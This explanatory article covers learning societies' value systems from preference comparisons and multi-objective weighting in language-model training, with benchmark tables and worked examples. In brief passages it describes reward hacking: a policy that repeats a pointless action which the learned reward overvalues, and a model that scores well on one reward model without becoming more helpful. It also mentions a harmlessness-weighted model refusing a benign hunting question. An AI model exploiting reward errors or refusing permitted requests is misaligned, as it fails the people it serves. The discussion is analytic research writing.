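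The learning problem has two levels. The outer level is to choose the groups and their weights to minimise this ratio, and the inner level requires the rewards to have the highest possible coherence. Without the inner level, the algorithm could improve its predictions of overall preferences by changing what the values mean, for example by including some fuel use in the "efficiency" reward. In practice, the algorithm approximates the coherence requirement by penalising errors on the value-by-value answers, and it increases the penalty when coherence on a value falls below the best level reached so far.

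### The learning loop

The algorithm, SVSL-P, works in five steps:

1. Fit rewards, weights and groups to a fixed set of comparisons, until coherence on every value and representativeness both reach 0.85.
2. Let the current policy act in the simulation with the weights of a randomly chosen group, and record what happens.
3. At regular intervals, show some of the people pairs of recorded trajectories and collect their answers.
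4. Move each person to the group whose weights fit their answers best, then adjust the rewards and weights to fit the answers better. Repeat this a few times.
5. Train the policy on the updated rewards and return to step 2.

Step 4 is a version of *expectation–maximisation*, a common method for problems with two unknowns that are each easy to find if we know the other. Here the unknowns are the groups and their weights, so the algorithm alternates between assigning people to groups and fitting each group's weights. For example, if a group with a weight of 0.3 on professionalism matches 80% of a firefighter's answers and a group with 0.6 matches 90%, the firefighter moves to the second group. That group's weights then shift a little towards the firefighter's answers.

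Such a procedure can get stuck in a poor solution, so during the first step the algorithm keeps several candidate solutions and occasionally changes one at random, adding or removing groups and altering the rewards and weights. It also merges groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.

A single policy network serves the whole society. It learns by envelope Q-learning and takes weights as an input, so entering a group's weights produces that group's policy.

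### Two measures for policies

The first three measures concern predictions. Two more concern the policies that result.

*Hypervolume* is the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed reference point; with two objectives, it is an area. For the delivery robot with reference point (0, 0), Policy C dominates a rectangle with area 8 × 5 = 40. A and D add nothing because each scores zero on one objective, and B would add 4. A different reference point would change these contributions, so hypervolumes are comparable only if they use the same reference point.

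*Maximum utility loss* is the most that anyone with linear priorities could lose by having to choose from the learned policies instead of the best ones. If an algorithm had found only A and D, an operator with equal weights would get 5 instead of C's 6.5. No other weights give a larger loss, so the maximum utility loss would be 1.5.

### The firefighter test

To create a society, the researchers first trained an agent on the true rewards and looked for weights that led to different Pareto-optimal policies. In the 400-state version of the firefighter scenario, they found five such sets of weights, or value systems, and simulated three people with each. Every simulated person had 200 trajectories to compare. Of these, 80% came from the person's own policy with some random actions mixed in, and the rest came from acting at random. The researchers used half of each person's comparisons for training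 and the other half for testing.

They compared SVSL-P with two other methods. SVSL is an offline baseline that learns rewards and groups from the fixed comparisons alone, and then trains policies on those rewards. PbMORL, which Mu, Luan and Jia published in 2024, learns a reward vector and a policy that takes weights as input, and collects new comparisons along the way. It does not form groups, so the researchers gave it 15 evenly spaced sets of weights and assigned each person to the one that fitted best. These are the averages over ten training runs, with the last two columns calculated from the groups' policies only:

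| Method | Groups | Representativeness | Coherence (professionalism, proximity) | Conciseness | Hypervolume | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | – | – | – | – | 40.5 | 0 |
| SVSL (offline) | 2 | 0.915 | 0.860, 0.858 | 0.163 | 0 | 46.7 |
| PbMORL | 2–4 | 0.922 | 0.863, 0.920 | 0.067 | 31.4 | 1.24 |
| SVSL-P | 4–5 | 0.968 | 0.967, 0.951 | 0.049 | 38.8 | 0.17 |

SVSL-P came closest to the true number of groups and did best on every measure except conciseness. Its policies reached 96% of the hypervolume that the true rewards allow. In one training run, its four groups gave professionalism weights of 0.00, 0.32, 0.55 and 1.00, while PbMORL had only two groups, with weights of 0.00 and 0.43. PbMORL's small number of groups explains part of its utility loss. When the researchers let it use the policies for all 15 sets of weights, its maximum utility loss fell from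 1.24 to 0.67.

### Good predictions, useless policies

The offline baseline (second row) predicted people's preferences almost as well as PbMORL did, with a representativeness of 0.915 against 0.922. But its policies had a hypervolume of zero, which means that none of them scored above zero on both values.

Good runs in this scenario take about ten steps and score at most about 7.5 on either value, so a loss of 46.7 means that the baseline's policies scored around −40 for some weights. Because no step can score below −1 and a run lasts at most 50 steps, the firefighter must have spent most of the run earning about −1 per step, the score for being incapacitated or for taking a pointless action, such as preparing equipment that is already prepared.

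A model can predict nine out of ten answers correctly and still lead to a policy that repeats a pointless action, because prediction and planning use the learned rewards differently. Suppose the network wrongly gives +0.2 instead of −1 to preparing the equipment again in some unusual state, such as when the fire is out but one person is still inside. If this happens at most twice in any recorded run, it changes that run's total by at most 2.4. An error of that size will rarely reverse a comparison between a competent run and a random one, so the model still predicts well. But planning searches for the policy with the highest total learned reward. Preparing the equipment again leaves the state unchanged, so the policy can repeat it 40 times, for a learned total of 8 and a true total of −40.

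The recorded comparisons thus test the rewards only in situations that people and random agents reach, while planning leads the agent to wherever the rewards are too high. Collecting feedback on the learner's own trajectories helps because it exposes these errors. When the policy starts to prepare the same equipment over and over, such runs appear in the comparisons, and people judge them worse on both values. The next update lowers the reward for this behaviour, which pushes the policy towards something else. Later in training, when most of the learner's runs are competent, it learns finer trade-offs between good runs from the same kind of comparison.

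SVSL-P and PbMORL both collect such feedback and both produced sensible policies, but they also received far more data than the offline baseline. The baseline had about 100 comparisons of each kind per person, or 1,500 in all. Under the published settings, SVSL-P collects judgements from 11 of the 15 people on 300 pairs each, every 500 steps for 200,000 steps, or about 1.3 million judged pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using the learner's own runs and how much from collecting about a thousand times as many comparisons. A baseline with 1.3 million comparisons of the original kind would separate the two effects.

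That number is also the biggest obstacle to using the method with real people, because each person would have to judge 88,000 pairs and give three answers for each. At ten seconds a pair, this would take more than 240 hours. By contrast, five training runs of the longest experiments took about seven hours on a laptop. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies* says that real applications would require fewer questions.

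PbMORL's questions would be even harder to answer, because people would have to compare trajectories under any weights the algorithm tries. For example, someone would have to say which incident they would prefer if proximity had 37% of the weight. SVSL-P's questions are only about people's own priorities and their own understanding of each value, which is a real advantage even if the method requires far too many questions.

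### The car test

The second test uses the simulated car described earlier, with its values of achievement, safety and comfort. Here the researchers found 14 value systems and simulated two people with each. They measured the utility loss against policies trained on the true rewards, since the true front is unknown:

| Method | Groups | Representativeness | Coherence (achievement, safety, comfort) | Hypervolume (in 100,000s) | Maximum utility loss |
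|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | – | – | – | 1.233 | 0 |
| SVSL (offline) | 1–5 | 0.771 | 0.775, 0.682, 0.628 | 0.475 | 18.6 |
| PbMORL | 5–9 | 0.890 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 | 1.191 | 1.78 |
| SVSL-P | 4–6 | 0.908 | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 | 1.175 | 1.52 |

SVSL-P's lead was much smaller than in the firefighter test. PbMORL's policies had a slightly larger hypervolume, and the difference in utility loss was well within the variation between training runs. SVSL-P modeled safety and comfort better than the competing algorithms, as one would expect from an algorithm that prioritizes coherence.

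Even so, its coherence on comfort is only 0.748, so the learned comfort reward contradicts about a quarter of people's judgements about comfort. Ties may be part of the reason. Many trips avoid bumps and are equally comfortable, but a neural network rarely gives two trips exactly the same total reward.

Whatever the cause, this mismatch makes the car's behaviour harder to explain. The policies are good, reaching 95% of the hypervolume that the true rewards allow. But "this group gives comfort 30% of the weight" would describe a quantity that often doesn't match what the group calls comfort. Good policies therefore don't guarantee an accurate account of the values, just as accurate predictions didn't guarantee good policies in the offline baseline.

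### Off the front, and two groups with one policy

In the firefighter test, only 47.1% of SVSL-P's groups got a policy that lay exactly on the reference front, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL. The small utility loss shows that the others were close. Some of them may also be Pareto-optimal, because the reference front contains only policies that are best for some set of weights and would leave out a policy like the delivery robot's B. Still, a fire brigade could not assume that its group's policy is Pareto-optimal.

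Sometimes two groups with different value systems ended up with the same policy, which need not be an error. The robot operators with weights of 0.4 and 0.7 on punctuality both want Policy C, but they would choose different policies if C became unavailable. Merging the groups would shorten the list but lose that information. The paper leaves open whether to merge them. Keeping them separate seems wise for explanation, though it makes no difference to choosing a policy today.

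The low conciseness is a more serious reason to doubt the groups. In the firefighter test, the two most similar groups differ on 4.9% of pairs, while a group's weights contradict 3.2% of its members' answers on average. In the car test, these figures are 4.4% and 9.2%. Because the average mismatch between a person and their group in the car test is about twice the difference between the two closest groups, which of those two groups a person belongs to is not very informative.

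### What simulated people cannot show

The 15 firefighters and 28 car passengers were all simulated, and they were ideal subjects for this method. Each one judged trajectories by a weighted sum of rewards, as the algorithm assumes. They all had the same true rewards, so a perfect shared grounding existed, and they came in clearly defined groups of identical people. The results therefore show that the algorithm can largely recover a linear society with a shared grounding if one exists, at least with two values, but they are not evidence that real societies are like that.

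A person with a threshold would be a simple counterexample. Suppose a passenger wants the fastest trip among those that hit nobody and drive over at most one bump. No weights reproduce this exactly, so the passenger would join whichever group fit best. The answers that the group's weights contradict would lower representativeness a little, and the council would never learn that the passenger had a limit. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies* suggests non-linear and context-dependent value systems as future work. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues favour weights that change under stated conditions, because such rules would remain easy to read. For example, a driver might put efficiency first until the car enters a densely populated area.

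In 2025, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt, Ossowski and Degli-Esposti applied an earlier form of the grouping method to real data on single choices rather than sequences of actions. In early 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues wrote that experiments with real data on sequential decisions had yet to take place.

Researchers could start such a study without training any policy, by showing many people the same few dozen pairs of trajectories and asking which trajectory in each pair is better on each value. If most pairs split people about 70% to 30% on which trajectory is safer, no shared grounding can have a coherence above about 0.7, whatever algorithm the researchers use. They would then know, before asking thousands more questions, that they need several groundings.

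They should also look at coherence person by person. Suppose a learned grounding fits 90% of people perfectly but contradicts half the answers of the other 10%, who mean something different by fairness. The average coherence is 0.95. SVSL-P reached the same figure on proximity in a society where everybody meant the same thing, so the average alone doesn't show whether a grounding is slightly wrong about everyone or badly wrong about a minority.

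## Value weights in language models

Researchers have also applied these methods to language models, whose designers may want responses that are helpful, harmless and perhaps funny. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Which Preferences to Train On?* treats writing a response as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy assigns a probability to each possible token. The rewards, such as one score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, come only when the response is complete. The return vector contains the average of each score over many prompts.

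An agent fits the same description, except that some of its tokens are commands, such as web searches, whose results become part of the next state. The language-model experiments below all score single written responses.

Language models differ from the firefighter scenario in two big ways. First, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the Pareto front. Second, the rewards usually come from other neural networks, trained on human or machine ratings of qualities such as helpfulness.

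### What a weight does in training

Engineers usually train the model to maximise a weighted sum of rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, show what the best policy looks like if nothing else restricts it:

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_m r_m(x,y)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r_i$ is the score on value $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight on that value divided by the strength of the penalty.

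Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a short answer of 100 words, with a helpfulness score of 1, or a long one of 300 words, with a score of 2. If helpfulness has weight λ = 1 and everything else has weight 0, the long answer becomes e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the short one, so its probability rises from 50% to 73%. The average length rises from 200 to 246 words, even though length itself has no weight.

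A small increase in $\lambda_i$ changes the average score on any attribute $j$ at a rate equal to the covariance between the scores on $i$ and $j$ among the model's current responses to the prompt. The covariance is positive if responses that score high on one attribute tend to score high on the other. We can therefore score a sample of responses to estimate the side effects of a small change in a weight before any training.

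The penalty also makes the best policy change gradually with the weights, whereas the delivery robot jumped from one policy to another at a corner weight. But with the penalty, raising the weight on helpfulness can lower average helpfulness when the weights have to add up to 1. For example, if every response's harmlessness score is twice its helpfulness score, moving weight from harmlessness to helpfulness weakens the total incentive, so average helpfulness falls.

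### Named attributes and a gate

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, a reward model that scores a response on 19 named attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. They fitted these scores to ratings from eight datasets. A second network, the gate, takes the prompt as input and produces weights for the attributes that add up to 1. They trained it on pairs of responses in which one was preferred. The gate is meant to give safety a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when a student needs help with algebra.

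On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The single-score model it was built on scored 83.6, and a model with more than 40 times as many parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM improved mainly on reasoning and difficult conversations, while the score on ordinary conversations fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The benchmark tests only the final choice, so it doesn't show that the weights explain it correctly.

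Because the weights depend on the prompt, no single set of weights describes ArmoRM's priorities. A policy that follows the gate can even have a dominated return vector. Take two prompts, with helpfulness listed before safety:

| Prompt | Options | Gate's weights | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous chemical | (3, 0) or (0, 2) | 0.2, 0.8 | (0, 2) |
| Algebra | (2, 0) or (0, 3) | 0.9, 0.1 | (2, 0) |

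The choices add up to (2, 2), but the two rejected options add up to (3, 3). I would still prefer the gate's choices, since a point of safety matters more when someone asks about a dangerous chemical. The mistake is adding up safety points from such different prompts.

Two of the datasets include a "helpfulness" rating, one from 200 annotators in the United States and the other from the language model GPT-4. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept the two as separate attributes because the raters followed different guidelines. Anyone measuring the weight given to helpfulness therefore has to decide whether to add the two attributes' weights together.

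Most of the attributes correlated strongly with verbosity. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute, chosen so that the correlation disappeared in a reference dataset. This correction gives verbosity a weight in the final score that doesn't appear in the gate's output. For example, if the gate gives helpfulness 0.6 and correctness 0.4, and the multiples are 0.5 and 0.25, verbosity has a weight of −(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) = −0.4. The correlation may also return once a model trained on these scores writes differently from the reference data.

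Giving a reward model separate outputs doesn't guarantee that its internal computation is orderly. *reward-lens* (2026) measures the depth in a network at which the difference between two responses' scores reaches half its final size. In a single-score reward model, this happened about 90% of the way through for every kind of comparison. In ArmoRM, which has separate outputs, it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair.

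### Requesting a score or a weight

A reward model only judges responses. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, trained a language model so that users could adjust its responses. They scored existing responses with several reward models, added the scores to the prompts, and trained the language model to reproduce each response from its prompt and scores. They then trained it further on the new responses it generated that scored well. After training, a user can request high scores in the prompt.

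If users have weights instead of target scores, the method converts the weights to targets. With two values, it sets the target for any value with a weight of at least one half to the highest score in the data. For a smaller weight w, it sets the target at a fraction 2w of the way up the range of scores. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 therefore give a target of the maximum on the first value and 60% of the range on the second. Equal weights give a target of the maximum on both, even if no response can reach both.

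The method produced better fronts than training a separate model for each of five sets of weights, and used 153 hours of GPU time instead of 1,477. Several successors use reinforcement learning to train a single model that takes the weights directly. They include MOC, from He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, MAESTRO, from *Which Preferences to Train On?*, and LambdaMix, from Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. The same number means something different in each:

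| Method | Effect of weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness |
|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | Requests the maximum helpfulness score and 60% of the range on harmlessness |
| MOC | Trains for a higher weighted sum, but also for average scores close to 0.7 and 0.3 |
| MAESTRO | Trains for the weighted sum of the raw scores |
| LambdaMix | Mixes two sets of added parameters 70 to 30, and weights scores that it first rescales among responses to the same prompt |

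Karouzos and Aletras point out that because LambdaMix rescales the raw scores, it need not maximise any fixed weighted sum of them. Its weights are therefore not stable exchange rates between the rewards, let alone measures of importance.

### Minimum levels instead of weights

*MAP* has the user set a minimum average score for each value, then looks for the policy that meets all the minimums while staying as close as possible to the original model. This policy has the exponential form given above, so the method only needs to find the λs, which it estimates from about 2,000 of the original model's responses before any training. If the search doesn't converge, the minimums can't all be met.

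Suppose a response scores 1 if it is harmless and 0 if not, and the user wants an average of 0.8. If the original model is harmless half the time, the odds of a harmless response must rise from 1 to 4, which requires a weight of λ = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the model is already harmless 70% of the time, the weight is only about 0.54, and at 80% it is zero. The weight measures how much training has to change the original model, so a value can have zero weight either because nobody cares about it or because the original model already satisfies it well enough.

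Wang, Le and colleagues set minimum scores for humour, helpfulness and harmlessness in a small language model, OPT-1.3B. When each minimum was the 70th percentile of the original model's scores, the weights were 12.8, 1.5 and 1.7 respectively. Humour's weight was more than eight times that of helpfulness because humour was hard to raise any further, not because anyone had judged it more important. Raising the minimums from the 50th to the 70th percentile increased humour's weight fivefold, but its average score rose only from 2.44 to 2.49.

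The table shows average scores for several targets. "Selection" means the original model writes several responses and the method picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. "Fine-tuning" means the model is retrained.

| Target | Humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.07 | −1.47 | 0.25 |
| Helpfulness at the 80th percentile, selection | 1.99 | −0.75 | −0.35 |
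| Harmlessness at the 80th percentile, selection | 1.97 | −1.86 | 0.97 |
| All three at the 70th percentile, selection | 2.49 | −1.29 | 0.66 |
| All three at the 70th percentile, fine-tuning | 2.17 | −2.28 | 0.97 |

Raising one value lowered the other two. Selection with all three targets raised all three scores, but fine-tuning with the same weights made the model much less helpful. It also cut a measure of coherence from 0.43 to 0.10, although the user had asked to keep coherence at its original level. The formula describes the best possible policy, and a trained network may end up far from it.

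In another test, the researchers drew targets at random and checked how often the resulting model improved on both helpfulness and harmlessness. With selection, it did so in 55% of cases, compared with 21% for random weights. With fine-tuning, it did so in 52%, compared with 35%. The method helps, but a user who sets two achievable minimums can't count on getting both. The minimums also apply to averages, not to every response.

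### Does behaviour follow the weight?

Karouzos and Aletras gave each trained model eleven sets of weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measured each objective's *span*, which is the difference between its highest and lowest average scores, and its *reversals*, which are steps at which its weight rises but its score falls.

The clearest result comes from school mathematics problems with extra instructions about format, length or word use. As the weight on accuracy rose from 0 to 1, a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.3% and the share of instructions it followed fell from 97.8% to 74.5%, with no reversals in either. On average, each increase in the weight raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points and lowered compliance by 2.3.

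Neither objective is a human value in the usual sense, but a program can check both, so learned rewards don't complicate this result. However, an answer counted as accurate only if it appeared inside a particular pair of tags, so some answers marked inaccurate may have been correct but in the wrong format.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers used learned reward models. They also retrained a 9-billion-parameter model with parts of the method switched off:

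| Training method | Span, helpfulness | Span, harmlessness | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.93 | 1.98 | 0.874 |
| Only the parameter mixture varies | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.814 |
| Only the reward weights vary | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.796 |
| Neither varies | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.820 |
| Weights written in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.776 |

LambdaMix had one reversal on helpfulness in ten steps and none on harmlessness. Changing the weights made little difference in the other versions, even though their hypervolumes look reasonably good. As with the game-playing agents that de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested, a good set of outcomes doesn't show that the agent follows the weights.

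Weights in a prompt can work, despite the result in the last row. MAESTRO also puts them there, in phrases such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and it covered the front well. Its training concentrates on the weights for which the current model performs worst. When its developers changed only this phrase, to name a pair of objectives it had not trained on, its scores still covered a range four to five times as wide as an untrained model's did with the same prompts. *MATO* (2026) likewise finds that untrained models respond unevenly to weights in a prompt. Nobody seems to have compared MAESTRO and LambdaMix directly.

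He et al. report a rank correlation of 1.00 between weights and results for MOC, compared with 0.78 and 0.91 for Rewards-in-Context on two pairs of values. But a model whose helpfulness rose by a thousandth of a point with each increase in the weight on helpfulness could also score 1.00, so the range of results is needed too.

Even when the span is large, the score of a single response can move in the opposite direction from the average. In an example from Karouzos and Aletras, the response to a question about manipulative marketing techniques had a harmlessness score of 10.6 when the weight on harmlessness was 1, 5.8 when it was 0.5, and 7.8 when it was 0. Users see individual responses, so an adjustment that works on average may look erratic to them.

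Most of these tests track only the objectives that the weights control, and *MAP*'s coherence scores show why this is not enough. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measures unrequested changes more systematically. It asks models in ordinary words to change attributes of a text, such as formality or reading difficulty, and finds severe side effects in every model it tests. The same measurements would show what else changes when someone adjusts a weight.

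### Scores and human judgement

A model can also learn to score well on a particular reward model without serving the value that the reward model is meant to measure. The MAESTRO paper rescored responses from several methods with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still outperformed the others, but the Pareto front of Rewards-in-Context collapsed. A user who asked Rewards-in-Context for more helpfulness would have got responses that scored higher on one helpfulness reward model but were not necessarily more helpful.

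Agreement between two reward models is a good test, but it doesn't show that people would agree, because both models may score long answers higher, for instance. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, MAESTRO lists deer and ducks if all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice about licences if the weights are equal, and refuses to answer if all the weight is on harmlessness. Many people would consider the answer with advice about licences at least as harmless as the refusal.

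He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would provide stronger evidence, but they follow common practice and use reward models. The other tests of weights described here also rely on automatic scores. A small study could show people unlabelled pairs of responses from neighbouring weights and ask which is more helpful and which is safer. In some pairs, the responses should be equal in length, to separate helpfulness from verbosity.

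### Serving people with different values

Despite these problems, there is a good case for keeping the rewards separate, because a model that responds to weights can serve both a nurse who wants frank medical detail and a teacher who wants caution.

When one setting has to serve everybody, Vamplew and colleagues suggest giving each person a utility function over the shared values and then combining the utilities fairly. One option is the *generalised Gini* function, which sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. Suppose one setting gives three people utilities of 9, 8 and 1, and another gives them 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher average, but with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the Gini function scores them 4.7 and 5.5, so it favours the second. Another option is to multiply the utilities and take the cube root, which gives 4.2 and 5.6. Multiplying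 one person's utilities by ten doesn't change the order of these scores, which helps when nobody knows how to compare people's scales.

In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues knew of no system that combined all of this. The PRISM dataset contains ratings of responses on several attributes and each rater's view of how much those attributes matter, so it could supply the utility functions. But it is entirely in English, and its raters were online workers.

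Letting each user choose the weights can also put other people at risk. A user who sets the weight on harmlessness to zero may want help harming someone else. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs and restricting them where necessary.

### Can we read a model's values off its weights?

Suppose a company publishes the weights it used in training, with 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. To interpret these weights in terms of human values, we would still need to know the scales of the rewards, who supplied the ratings and how strongly training penalised departures from the model's original behaviour.

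We would also need to know what that original behaviour was. If a harmless response scores 1 and a harmful one 0, training with λ = 1 takes a model that was harmless 50% of the time to 73%, and one that was harmless 90% of the time to 96%. The two models have the same value weights, which describe the direction and strength of the push in training, but the first gives a harmful answer about seven times as often because it was harmful more often before training.

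As with the delivery robot, different weights can lead to the same behaviour. In another of Karouzos and Aletras's tasks, a model had to rewrite comments so that they kept their wording but revealed less about the writer. Five of the eleven settings produced the same pair of average scores, perhaps because the model gave the same rewrites each time.
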